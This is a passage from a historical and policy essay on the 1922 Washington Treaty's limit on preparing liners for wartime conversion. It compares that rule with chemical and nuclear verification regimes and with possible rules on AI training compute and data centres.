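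A second agreement, signed on 17 July 1937, almost certainly did include the clause. Stanhope told the Lords that Britain had asked Germany to accept the same terms as the London treaty of 1936, and that Germany had agreed on condition that the Soviet Union accepted similar obligations (Hansard, 1937). The German legal survey *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1937) reports that most of the new agreement repeated the London treaty word for word, with the articles in the same order. A footnote to that sentence discusses Article 9, the clause on merchant ships, and adopts Stanhope's reading that a country could store guns for them ashore in peacetime.

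The agreement took effect on 4 November 1937. In April 1939 Germany renounced the 1935 agreement and the part of the 1937 agreement that required the two countries to exchange warship information. But Germany promised in its memorandum, in World War II Database's *No. 22* (1939), to keep the 1937 agreement's "qualitative provisions", which limited types of ship and gun rather than total numbers. In the London treaty, the merchant-ship clause is in the same part as those limits, so Germany was probably still formally bound by that clause when the war began.

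The German navy then converted cargo ships into disguised raiders, which approached merchant ships under false names and flags. The *Kormoran* was one of the largest. She was nearly complete, under the name *Steiermark*, when war broke out, and the navy commissioned her in October 1940. She had six 5.9-inch guns behind hinged plates and other covers, along with torpedo tubes and mines. Stiffening her decks for those guns would have been lawful in peacetime, since they were under both the 6-inch limit and the 6.1-inch limit that applied to Germany.

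On 19 November 1941 the Australian cruiser *Sydney*, with eight 6-inch guns, challenged the *Kormoran* off Western Australia. The Germans claimed their ship was the Dutch freighter *Straat Malakka*, and the *Sydney* came within about a mile to check. The *Kormoran* then raised her own flag and opened fire with guns and torpedoes. The *Sydney* hit the *Kormoran*'s engine room and set her on fire, but the *Sydney* drifted away burning and sank with all 645 people on board. The Germans had to scuttle the *Kormoran*, and more than 300 of them survived. Their testimony is the main evidence for how the fight began.

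The *Kormoran* succeeded as much through surprise as through her guns. At ordinary battle range, the *Sydney* would probably have won. Three days later, the British cruiser *Devonshire* sank another raider, the *Atlantis*, with 8-inch guns while staying out of reach of the raider's 5.9-inch guns. In that fight, at least, the gap between cruiser guns and the largest guns the treaty let merchant ships be prepared to carry worked as the negotiators of 1922 might have hoped. It did not protect the *Sydney*, which had no 8-inch guns and came too close for range to matter. A treaty rule on stiffened decks or magazines could not have stopped a captain from disguising his ship with a false name.

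Preparing a merchant ship before the war did not guarantee success either. The Italian *RAMB I*, built in peacetime with conversion in mind, met the New Zealand cruiser *Leander* in the Indian Ocean in February 1941. The *Leander*'s 6-inch guns set the Italian ship on fire within minutes, and she blew up and sank.

Raiders did best against merchant ships. The British government gave figures in Hansard (1953) for the merchant ships that enemy surface raiders sank or captured in the war.

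| Raiders | Merchant ships sunk or captured | Tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| German warships | 78 | 392,162 |
| German converted merchant ships | 129 | 800,611 |
| Japanese warships | 24 | 99,299 |
| Japanese converted merchant ships | 5 | 36,667 |

Converted ships accounted for two-thirds of the tonnage that German surface raiders took. The British identified only ten of these converted raiders, which took an average of about 13 ships and 80,000 tons each. Japan had much less success. It converted 14 merchant ships into armed merchant cruisers but used few of them as raiders for long. One of its best, the *Hokoku Maru*, sank in 1942 after a fight with an Indian minesweeper and the *Ondina*, a Dutch tanker with one gun for self-defence. By the end of 1943 Japan had lost five of the 14 and, mainly because it needed transports, had converted seven into other types of ship.

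The British and German records differ partly because the two navies used converted ships for different work. British liners on patrol had to stay where warships and submarines could find them. German raiders could choose remote waters and run from anything dangerous, so modest guns were enough for raiding.

### Liners as aircraft carriers

Turning a liner into an aircraft carrier took much more work than arming it. Shipyards had to remove its upper decks, build a hangar and flight deck, install lifts and add protected tanks for aviation fuel.

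The British navy converted the *Pretoria Castle* twice, which allows a direct comparison. It took her over in October 1939 and in November commissioned her as an armed merchant cruiser with eight 6-inch guns. In July 1942 it bought her and sent her to be rebuilt as a carrier, which took about a year.

Japan's *Junyo* and *Hiyo*, begun as the liners *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru*, had the advantage of being designed for conversion. Their designs included extra height between decks for hangars, space for lifts, a stronger main deck and provision for aviation fuel tanks. The navy bought both ships in February 1941, before their launch, and commissioned the *Junyo* in May 1942 and the *Hiyo* in July.

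| Ship | Converted into | Navy acquired ship or work began | In service | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rawalpindi* | Armed merchant cruiser | August 1939 | By 19 October 1939 | Under 8 weeks |
| *Pretoria Castle* | Armed merchant cruiser | October 1939 | November 1939 | Under 2 months |
| *Ranpura* | Armed merchant cruiser | September 1939 | December 1939 | About 3 months |
| *Long Island* | Small carrier | March 1941 | June 1941 | About 3 months |
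| *Audacity* | Small carrier | January 1941 | June 1941 | About 5 months |
| *Pretoria Castle* | Carrier | July 1942 | July 1943 | About 12 months |
| *Junyo* | Carrier | February 1941 | May 1942 | About 15 months |
| *Hiyo* | Carrier | February 1941 | July 1942 | About 17 months |

The Japanese times are not strictly comparable with the others, since the yards were also finishing ships that had never sailed. Still, I see no sign that years of preparation made the conversion fast. The preparation did produce better carriers. The *Junyo* could operate about 50 aircraft and make 25 knots, so she could sail with the main fleet, and her aircraft fought in the battle of the Santa Cruz Islands in October 1942. The *Pretoria Castle* had room for about 20 aircraft and was too slow for fleet work, so the British used her mostly for trials and training. A shipyard can add a flight deck to almost any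 large ship, but it cannot easily make a slow ship fast or add height between its decks.

The two small carriers in the table began as cargo ships. Americans converted the *Long Island* in about three months, no longer than it took to arm the *Ranpura*. The British made the *Audacity* from a captured German ship, the *Hannover*. She had a flight deck but no hangar, so her few fighters stayed in the open. Neither carrier could have fought in a fleet battle, but aircraft from the *Audacity* defended convoys against submarines and German bombers until a submarine sank her in December 1941.

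Even if the Washington Treaty had still been in force, Article XIV might not have covered the Japanese fittings for aircraft. The clause dealt with guns, which had been the main danger from converted liners in 1914. By 1942 a converted liner could be far more useful to a fleet as a carrier than any had been as a cruiser.

### What held the conversions up?

The clause delayed British conversions by the time it took to build magazines and install mountings after the navy acquired a ship. No record separates this from the rest of the work, but the whole conversion often took less than two months, so the delay can hardly have been more than a few weeks.

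If peacetime magazines and mountings would have saved four weeks on each of the Royal Navy's 41 ships, the clause deprived Britain of roughly 164 ship-weeks of service. That is about 4 per cent of the total if each ship served as a cruiser for two years on average. But the loss came at a bad time, because the *Admiral Graf Spee* and the *Deutschland* had left Germany before the war began and were already hunting merchant ships in the autumn of 1939.

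The clause had even less effect on later conversions. The *Atlantis* sailed on her first raid at the end of March 1940, seven months after the war began, and the *Kormoran* in December 1940. By then the German navy had had ample time to do everything the clause had forbidden in peacetime. The rule might have delayed Germany more than it delayed Britain, because prepared raiders could have gone to sea in the first weeks of the war, before Britain had organised its convoys. But nothing shows that Germany held back because of the 1937 agreement, and its navy also had to find crews and supplies and disguise the ships.

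Britain's stockpile was large enough that guns did not limit the number of its armed merchant cruisers. Britain also armed many more merchant ships for defence, mostly with other guns. Maritime Archives reports that it fitted some 1,900 ships with defensive weapons in the first six months of the war, or more than 70 a week. Typically, the ship carried a 4-inch gun at the stern. By the end of 1940 the total was 3,400 ships, well short of the planned 5,500. These ships competed with the liners for gunners, mountings and dockyard space.

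Crews were a larger demand. The *Ranpura* needed 323 men as a cruiser, so 41 similar ships would have needed about 13,000. The navy filled many places with reservists and with merchant seamen who agreed to serve under naval discipline. The clause did not restrict this recruitment.

Much of the variation in conversion times probably came from the order in which ships reached a dockyard and how busy the yard was. The *Rawalpindi* and the *Ranpura* belonged to the same class and both received eight 6-inch guns, yet the *Rawalpindi* was on patrol in October and the *Ranpura* entered service in December. Differences in peacetime stiffening could explain some of that gap, but neither ship is known to have been better prepared.

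Canada's experience supports this explanation. Its navy acquired three small liners of the same design, built in 1930, and converted them to carry old British 6-inch guns. The Canadian War Museum's *HMCS Prince Robert Refitted as an Armed Merchant Cruiser* describes the work as "extensive conversions". The *Prince Robert* entered service at the end of July 1940, but the *Prince Henry* and the *Prince David* were not ready until December. The three ships were larger than any others in the Canadian navy at the time, and Canadian shipyards had little experience of such work.

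## Can a treaty limit how easily civilian equipment is turned to war?

Keeping magazines and gun mountings out of British liners before 1939 delayed each ship's conversion for war by a few weeks at most. Whether that delay matters depends on what the other side does in the meantime.

Suppose two rival navies plan to arm liners. A conversion takes eight weeks from scratch, or four if the ship already has a magazine and mountings. One navy starts in secret, and the other notices a week later and starts too.

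| Situation | First navy ready | Rival ready | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, and both navies prepared their ships | Week 4 | Week 5 | 1 week |
| Both navies keep a rule against preparation | Week 8 | Week 9 | 1 week |
| One navy breaks the rule and nobody finds out | Week 4 | Week 9 | 5 weeks |

If both navies keep the rule, neither gains on the other, but their governments have four more weeks to settle the dispute. If one navy cheats, its lead grows from one week to five. A limit on convertibility therefore gives governments more time but also increases the reward for cheating, so it is worth having only if a rival has a fair chance of detecting a violation in peacetime.

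Hughes wanted a limit for another reason: caps on warships make uncounted ships more valuable. The opposing argument is that convertible ships serve as a reserve, so a country that has them can manage with a smaller navy in peacetime. If the treaty had removed the military value of Britain's liners, the Admiralty would have had a reason to ask for even more than the 70 cruisers it wanted in 1927. A strict limit also favours a country with a large navy and few civilian ships, which in the 1920s meant the United States.

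### Five ways to write the rule

A treaty could limit the civilian objects themselves. In 1922 this would have meant a ceiling on each country's fast liners, and nobody would have had to determine what a particular ship was for. But liners made money carrying mail and passengers, and Britain, which had the most of them, would have lost the most. The experts at Washington rejected this kind of limit for civilian aircraft.

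Even the victors in a war can find such a rule hard to impose. After 1919 the Allies tried to restrict arms production in Germany, where many of the 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) report that Germany argued it needed the factories to earn money for reparations. The Allies told their inspectors to separate general machinery from machinery meant for war production, such as gun lathes, but many machines could serve both purposes. One firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery under cover of railway work.

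Limiting features is less drastic. A drafter could cap a liner's speed, the strength of its decks or the height between them, and an inspector could measure the finished ship without having to prove what anyone intended. The London treaty of 1930 did this for naval auxiliaries by limiting their speed to 20 knots. But the features of a liner that mattered most to a navy, most clearly speed, were often the ones passengers paid for. A list of features also goes out of date. In 1922 a drafter worried about converted liners would have thought of guns and speed, but twenty years later the space between the *Junyo*'s decks mattered more than either, because it could hold aircraft.

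Article XIV limited preparations instead. This interferes little with trade, because a shipping company has no commercial use for an ammunition magazine. But someone has to judge the purpose of the work, and a navy can prepare ashore. New weapons can also make preparation on board unnecessary. Russian and Chinese designers have developed missile launchers that fit inside a standard shipping container. A container ship can carry one without any change to its structure, so a clause about work done "in merchant ships" would not cover it.

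Governments can also regulate conduct in war instead of peacetime preparation, as the 1907 Hague rules on converted merchant ships did. Such rules require no shipyard inspections and cost honest shipowners nothing. But they apply only in wartime, when the parties trust each other least, and a victim can respond only after the damage is done. They also don't prevent stockpiling. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production or storage.

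The last option is to count convertible objects in the military totals. This answers Kato's complaint most directly, because a country that wants more liners has to give up some cruisers. But it is hard to decide how much a liner should count. American estimates in 1927 gave Britain at least forty suitable liners, which implied about eight for the United States. If the London treaty had counted each liner as a quarter of a 7,000-ton cruiser, Britain would have used up 70,000 tons of its allowance of 339,000, and the United States only 14,000. At half a cruiser each, the figures would have been 140,000 and 28,000. Choosing a half instead of a quarter would therefore have left Britain room for ten fewer cruisers. No calculation could have settled which fraction was right, because an armed liner could stop freighters as well as a cruiser could but had little hope of surviving a battle with one.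 The totals would also have changed whenever a company launched, sold or scrapped a liner.

The Washington Treaty used a version of this method in Article XI, which treated a ship as a warship if a government took it over in peacetime for fighting. That avoided the problem of weighting, but it did not cover a liner still in commercial service.

### Telling military use from civilian use

Most of these rules work only if other countries can find out what a ship carries or what its builders meant it for. Finding out has drawbacks, and Vaynman and Volpe base their theory of arms control on them. They point out that nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have agreed to limit a good deal of it, so dual use alone cannot explain why some negotiations fail.

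They look at two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It is high if the military version looks different from the civilian one, is designed and produced differently, operates in different places, and takes a long time to convert from civilian equipment. Integration is how many uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy, and it tends to grow as the technology gets cheaper. Nuclear technology is expensive and has only a few uses, in isolated places, so its integration is low. Ships have a great many uses, so their integration is high.

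If civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, a government needs inspectors to detect cheating. If the technology is also highly integrated, those inspectors will see much more than they need to. The Clydebank shipyard that built the *Lusitania* also built the battlecruiser *Hood*. A foreign inspector checking a liner's decks there would have needed her structural drawings and access to the yard. He could have learned how the yard worked its steel, what warships it was building and how quickly it could build more in a war. The owners would have worried about commercial secrets, and the Admiralty about helping an enemy choose targets. A closer inspection would have checked the liner more reliably but also revealed more about the yard's other work.

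An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to catch serious cheating, but no more than the inspected country will tolerate. Vaynman and Volpe expect the two properties to determine whether any level of inspection meets both conditions.

| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects. Long-range rockets since 1970 | Possible with intrusive inspections. Nuclear technology |
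| **Many uses** | Possible with little or no inspection. Warships, aircraft, artillery | "Dead zone", with few or no workable agreements. Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 |

They tested this on 24 military technologies, splitting some into periods for a total of 29 cases. Five cases fell into the dead zone. States reached an agreement on only one of them, biological weapons, and that agreement has no verification system.

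The American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons, which began in 1978, show how the two problems combine. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which the Americans regarded as a civilian vehicle. Close inspection might have resolved the argument, but in 1984 the Reagan administration reported that the information it disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk". Several rounds of talks produced no agreement.

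In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets had put their missiles in underground silos and were launching larger space rockets from well-known sites. The Americans could now tell them apart and dropped the demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Civilian and military versions of a technology can therefore become easier to tell apart, and a treaty might deliberately bring this about by requiring them to look different or stay in different places.

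The theory is better at explaining why an agreement is difficult than at predicting whether one will be reached. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately leave out politics and the balance of power, and they rated each technology as high or low on each property when they already knew how the negotiations had turned out. They also have only five cases, and in some, such as motor vehicles, governments may have seen little to gain from a limit. The anti-satellite talks are stronger evidence because the negotiators complained about both problems.

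### Where do merchant ships belong?

Vaynman and Volpe rate ships as easy to distinguish and highly integrated. Warships have large guns, armour and advanced engines, and shipyards build them individually from special materials, while merchant ships are mass-produced by simpler methods. The two usually fly different flags and sail in different patterns. Apart from a few "notable exceptions", such as the decoy ships that lured submarines in both world wars, navies have rarely used civilian ships. This explains why the Washington powers could limit battleships without inspectors. A battleship is easy to tell apart from other ships and takes years to build in a yard that foreigners can watch.

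The liners of the 1920s fit this description poorly. Yards built them one at a time, often alongside warships, and some were as fast as older cruisers. Armed merchant cruisers were too common in both world wars to be a minor exception. Article XIV also dealt with whether a liner was ready to become a warship, which is a harder question than whether a ship already was one.

Merchant ships do badly on all four tests of distinguishability. A liner with stiffened decks looked almost the same as one without them. The same yard built both from the same kind of steel, and both sailed the same routes until war broke out. Converting a liner took weeks, while building a cruiser took years. Because ships are also highly integrated, preparing them for war falls in the dead zone, where the theory predicts that limits will fail.

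Yet five powers agreed to Article XIV. They managed this by doing without verification, as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did fifty years later. They also exempted the preparation that caused the most trouble for an observer, the stiffening of decks, for guns up to a size they would accept. The clause does not refute the theory, but it suggests that states can agree on a rule in the dead zone if each accepts not knowing whether the others are keeping it. That is easier when cheating would gain the others only a few weeks.

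Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in this group. For such technologies, they recommend regulating what states do with them instead, because other countries can observe the effects of an action more easily than whether a state has a capability. They accept that a victim could then respond only after being harmed.

### Chemical weapons and the test of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses a similar problem with far more elaborate rules. Its parties may not make, hold or use chemical weapons, or engage in "any military preparations" to use them. Many of the ingredients also have ordinary industrial uses, so the treaty could not simply ban a list of substances.

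The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. According to the text published by the OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, every toxic chemical or ingredient for making one is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against toxic chemicals and law enforcement.

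The Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for permitted purposes would be as hard to apply as the words "for the purpose of converting" in Article XIV, except that it also requires the types and quantities of the chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose. An inspector can therefore check the stated purpose against the stock. If a laboratory says it is testing gas masks and holds twenty tonnes of nerve agent, the inspector can reject that explanation because of the amount. A similar test in Article XIV would have helped a naval attaché aboard a liner. A company could explain one strengthened patch of deck as the base for a winch, but it would have struggled to explain eight of them along the sides with clear fields of fire.

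The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine how closely inspectors check each one. A new, unlisted poison is still a weapon if someone intends to use it as one, so the ban does not go out of date as a list of ship features would. Governments had to declare the relevant chemicals and plants within 30 days and must update the declaration every year. Inspectors check Schedule 1 chemicals, which have little or no peaceful use, through on-site inspection and monitoring instruments. For Schedules 2 and 3, they combine data from governments with visits. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) adds that the organisation can carry out "challenge inspections" at a member's request, and that a network of approved laboratories analyses samples independently.

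OPCW inspections are heaviest at sites with the least legitimate business to disturb. Inspectors must also protect confidential information and use the least intrusive methods that will do the job. Negotiators accepted these limits to secure an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical weapons had a narrow role in armed forces while the chemical industry was tied to much of the economy, so the pressure to restrict inspections came from companies worried about trade secrets.

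One provision of the Chemical Weapons Convention limits convertibility directly. A government that wants to convert a former chemical weapons plant to peaceful use needs permission, and the converted plant must be no more capable of returning to weapons production than any other peaceful plant that does not handle Schedule 1 chemicals. Because the comparison is with ordinary civilian industry, the drafters did not have to specify how many weeks a reconversion should take. An equivalent rule for liners would have required a subsidised ship to be no easier to arm than an unsubsidised ship of the same size and speed.

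Unlike Article XIV, the convention bans the weapon itself, in war as well as in peace, so any preparation to use it is unlawful. In 1922 an armed merchant cruiser was a lawful warship, and Article XIV restricted preparation for something all five powers expected to do once a war started. A government has much less reason to accept inspectors to enforce that kind of limit.

### Nuclear material and the test of time

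Nuclear safeguards try to give warning when civilian nuclear programs are turned to weapons, and mostly don't limit how easily that can be done. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium and run reactors. In return, they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that no nuclear material goes into weapons. The aim, according to an IAEA account, is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material.

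The agency has set figures for both "significant" and "timely". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, it is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For natural uranium, which needs much more processing, it is 10 tonnes.

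What counts as "timely" depends on conversion time, the agency's term for the time needed to turn material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months |

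These estimates assume the worst case, in which the country already has the factories it needs, has tested its methods on substitute materials and has built the rest of the bomb. In the terms of Article XIV, it has made every preparation. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the American non-proliferation research group NPEC, reproduces the rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. The IAEA may accept a longer period in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

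This system allows a high degree of readiness in exchange for inspections. It is weakest for the most convertible materials, in the top row of the table. A government that learns of a theft of plutonium metal after a week has only a few days before the parts are finished. Detection is useful only if there is time to respond, and for these materials there may not be. Limits on the materials themselves would help more than quicker inspections.

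A state can also cheat on the count. The IAEA lists methods such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another site during an inspection. Even a perfect count of declared material would miss a secret plant. Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues (1994), in a report for the US Department of Energy, described the agency's effort to strengthen its system so that it could also give assurance that there were no undeclared activities. The agency now asks for the design of a new facility as soon as a government decides to build it, whereas naval attachés had no right to see the design of a liner.

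Inspection on this scale is possible because nuclear sites are isolated, so a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but according to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials' concern was limited to the nuclear industry. The officials also saw that inspection would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

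However, the obligations are unequal. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the agency checks only selected facilities and governments can withdraw material from the checks. Article XIV bound the world's strongest navies on the same terms, and none would have welcomed inspectors in its shipyards.

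Converting a liner would have been easier to detect than diverting plutonium, because liners sailed to a timetable. If an Atlantic liner due in New York had been in a dockyard instead, its absence would have been noticed within weeks. Ordinary commerce therefore provided something close to timely detection of the conversion itself, at no cost, but not of earlier preparation, which was all that Article XIV restricted.

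### Was Article XIV an empty gesture?

Article XIV was arguably empty, because it left room for nearly everything the Admiralty had paid for before 1914 and for the guns that mail ships were to carry under American law. It is hard to find anything a signatory was doing in 1921 that the article made it stop.

The drafters could also write strict rules when they wanted to. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States lists what a navy had to strip from a condemned battleship and gives the powers six months from the treaty's entry into force to disable the first group of ships and eighteen months to finish scrapping them, while Article XIV has no comparable list or deadlines.

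The best defence of the treaty's milder treatment of liners is that they had to go on carrying passengers, while a scrapped battleship had no further job to do. Treating liners as severely would have damaged a civilian industry. British shipyards also still had to build magazines after the navy took the liners in 1939, which suggests that the rule had some effect. But shipowners would not have wanted to lose cargo space to an empty magazine in any case, and there is no record of a navy that asked for one and gave up because of the treaty.

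The more favourable verdict is that Article XIV was a modest rule, suited to what the powers could see and agree on. The treaty's rules for aircraft carriers support this. A carrier with any gun above 6 inches could have no more than ten guns, not counting anti-aircraft guns and those of 5 inches or less, while other carriers had no limit on the number. The negotiators drew the same 6-inch line for carriers and merchant ships, which suggests that they regarded larger guns as the real danger. Article XIV kept those guns out of plans for liners, which met at least part of Kato's complaint, and it cost shipping companies almost nothing. Later negotiators kept its wording nearly intact in 1930 and 1936.

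However, the clause forbade ammunition magazines that outsiders had little chance of finding, and its limit on guns may have been unnecessary, since a liner could not easily have carried heavier guns than the limit allowed. A critic could say that the powers agreed to the rule because it forbade only what none of them wanted to do.

But a promise that gives up little can be worth making as insurance against an unlikely arms race, even if the race never starts. In 1921 nobody knew whether navies would start paying for heavily armed liners. The press reported during the conference on the idea of banning subsidies for such ships, which shows that someone thought navies might.

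To choose between the verdicts, we would need to know what the five powers would have done without the clause. The closest evidence is from after it lapsed, when Japan and Italy were not bound by any such rule and built ships designed from the start for conversion. This favours the modest-rule verdict only slightly, because both countries were already arming for war and the clause might have allowed part of that work anyway.

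## What would a similar rule for AI chips and data centres say?

Article XIV covered liners because navies could turn them into cruisers. The nearest equivalent in AI is the data centre, a building full of computers that companies use to develop AI models and run them for customers.

The model behind a chatbot is mainly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which a computer repeatedly uses them to make predictions about text or other data, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly. Running a finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic but leaves the weights unchanged. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

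AI chips do many thousands of these operations at once. Training a large model takes far more chips than fit in one computer, so operators fill racks with them and connect the racks with fast network links. The chips also need a lot of electricity and cooling. With their supporting equipment, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, draw about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes.

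Lawmakers count operations because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model. The evidence for this pattern, known as the scaling laws, goes back more than a decade, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### How long does a training run take?

If a run needs C operations, and N chips each sustain r operations a second, the run lasts:

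T = C/(N × r)

An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data, so half that speed is a reasonable assumption. At half speed, 100,000 H100s do 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days.

| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 231 days | 6.3 years |
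| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 231 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

The two larger totals matter in law. Extra duties apply to developers at 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and at 10²⁶ in California.

A drafter can also use the formula to choose a limit on chips. If a run of 10²⁶ operations should take at least 90 days, a site can have at most about 25,700 chips of this speed. If it should take at least a year, the limit falls to about 6,300. Newer chips are several times faster, so a lasting rule would have to limit a site's total operations per second instead of its number of chips.

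### Article XIV, rewritten

A version of the clause for AI might read: *No operator shall prepare a civilian data centre for prohibited training, except by installing the power, cooling and network links needed for groups of up to 25,000 AI chips.* "Prohibited training" could mean any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a ban is hypothetical, since neither European nor American law bans training runs because of their size.

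The first difficulty is deciding what the rule should cover. A liner was a single, identifiable ship with an owner, but in a data centre one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may rent the chips from another country. If the rule applied to buildings, a developer could avoid it by spreading one training run over five sites with 25,000 chips each. If it applied to every chip, it would cover university laboratories. The best unit is probably a group of chips linked well enough to train one model, but developers can also train a model on several groups that exchange data only occasionally.

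"Preparation" is harder still, because nearly everything that would shorten the change to a forbidden run has an ordinary commercial purpose.

| Preparation in a data centre | Nearest equivalent in a liner | Commercial purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Spare power and cooling | Stiffened deck | Room to add customers |
| Fast links across the whole site | Magazine | Training lawful models |
| Spare chips in a warehouse | Guns stored ashore | Repairs and expansion |
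| Training software ready to load | Conversion plans in an office | Everyday development |

An empty ammunition magazine in a liner was good evidence of a breach, but links between chips across a whole data centre are weaker evidence, because a company that trains lawful models needs them too. A company that only runs models for customers hardly needs them, since each copy of a model usually runs on a few hundred chips at most.

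A numerical limit on computing also lacks the physical basis that the six-inch limit had in 1922. Six inches was about the largest gun that a crew could work by hand on a stiffened deck, and a gun that size needed much the same deck in 1936 as in 1922. No similar physical limit exists at 10²⁶ operations, and better training methods produce the same ability with less computing. If they halved the operations needed each year, a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year, and a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2029 would produce what took 8 × 10²⁶ in 2026.

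Lawmakers already face the problem that a limit can become too loose for dangerous models as methods improve, and too strict for small companies as computing gets cheaper. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under its strictest duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the 10²⁵ threshold suited the handful of models it first covered and might soon fail. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, predicting that a draft American bill with the same threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

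Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, adds that developers may design models to stay just under a threshold. The alternatives in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) include test scores, revenue, number of users and model size. A test score is closer to what lawmakers care about, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate an operation count before a training run begins.

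Article XIV left it unclear whether private companies had to obey. The same gap in an AI rule would make it nearly useless, because companies own most of the large data centres. California and New York put duties only on the developer, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which never became law, would also have bound the companies that supply computing power. A rule on preparation would have to bind those suppliers, since they install the power and the links. A shipping line that strengthened a deck usually knew both what it was building and why, but a supplier of computing power may not know what its customers are training, and the customers don't control the building.

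### Three kinds of conversion

The 1922 clause dealt with one change, the conversion of liners into cruisers. A data centre or a model can change in at least three ways, and each would need a different rule.

| Conversion | What has to change | Rough conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Liner to armed merchant cruiser, 1939 | Guns, magazines and crew | Often under two months |
| Commercial to military use of AI | Contract, cleared staff, secure connection | Days to months |
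| Running models to training them | Software, and sometimes network links | Hours or days if the links exist |
| Permitted to forbidden training | The length of the run, or the instructions | None |

The times for AI are estimates, and a military customer with unusual security needs could take much longer.

Commercial AI can be put to military use without any change to the chips or the building. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described reports that Anthropic, which also sells models to the public, had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. The Hague rules of 1907 required a converted liner to carry the outward marks of a warship, but a model used by an intelligence agency has no such marks. That month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off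 all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security grounds that it did not define. The order suggests that officials treated commercial models as militarily valuable without any conversion.

Switching a data centre from running models to training them is the closest match to the conversion Article XIV tried to slow down, because it depends partly on hardware. The operator stops serving customers, loads training software and starts the run. But some chips designed for running models are poor at training, and a site with slow links between its racks cannot train a very large model efficiently. A treaty could therefore allow data centres built only for running models and restrict the links that would make them good at training.

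But an operator can convert part of a data centre and keep the rest running, whereas a liner missed its sailings while it was in a dockyard. An operator with 100,000 chips could secretly use a tenth of them for a forbidden run and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 231 days, while the other nine-tenths went on serving customers.

Newer training methods also weaken the distinction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is trained to favour whatever worked. Much of the computing goes into running the model to produce those attempts, so a site built for running models can do a useful share of the training.

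A developer can go from permitted to forbidden training without converting any equipment. Suppose the limit on a training run is 10²⁶ operations. A run on 100,000 chips that has lawfully reached 9 × 10²⁵ would reach the limit in another 2.3 days, using the same chips, links and software.

A rule may also forbid training for certain purposes. Amodei proposes a waiting period in which developers may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. A researcher could break such a rule by giving the model a different task. Inspecting the building beforehand would reveal no special preparations, because the working data centre is itself the preparation.

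### Laws and proposals at the end of 2026

Rules on AI infrastructure can limit possession (who may have the chips), preparation, or use (what people do with them). Most American and European rules limit use.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties for its developer. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to the text in Counsel Stack, a legal database. California's duties apply to anyone who has started training and has used, "or intends to use", that much computing power. Like Article XIV, the test depends on purpose, but a developer's plan is good evidence of that purpose, because a run of that size needs chips and money set aside for it. A federal draft of June 2026 kept the 10²⁶ threshold and added a minimum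 revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

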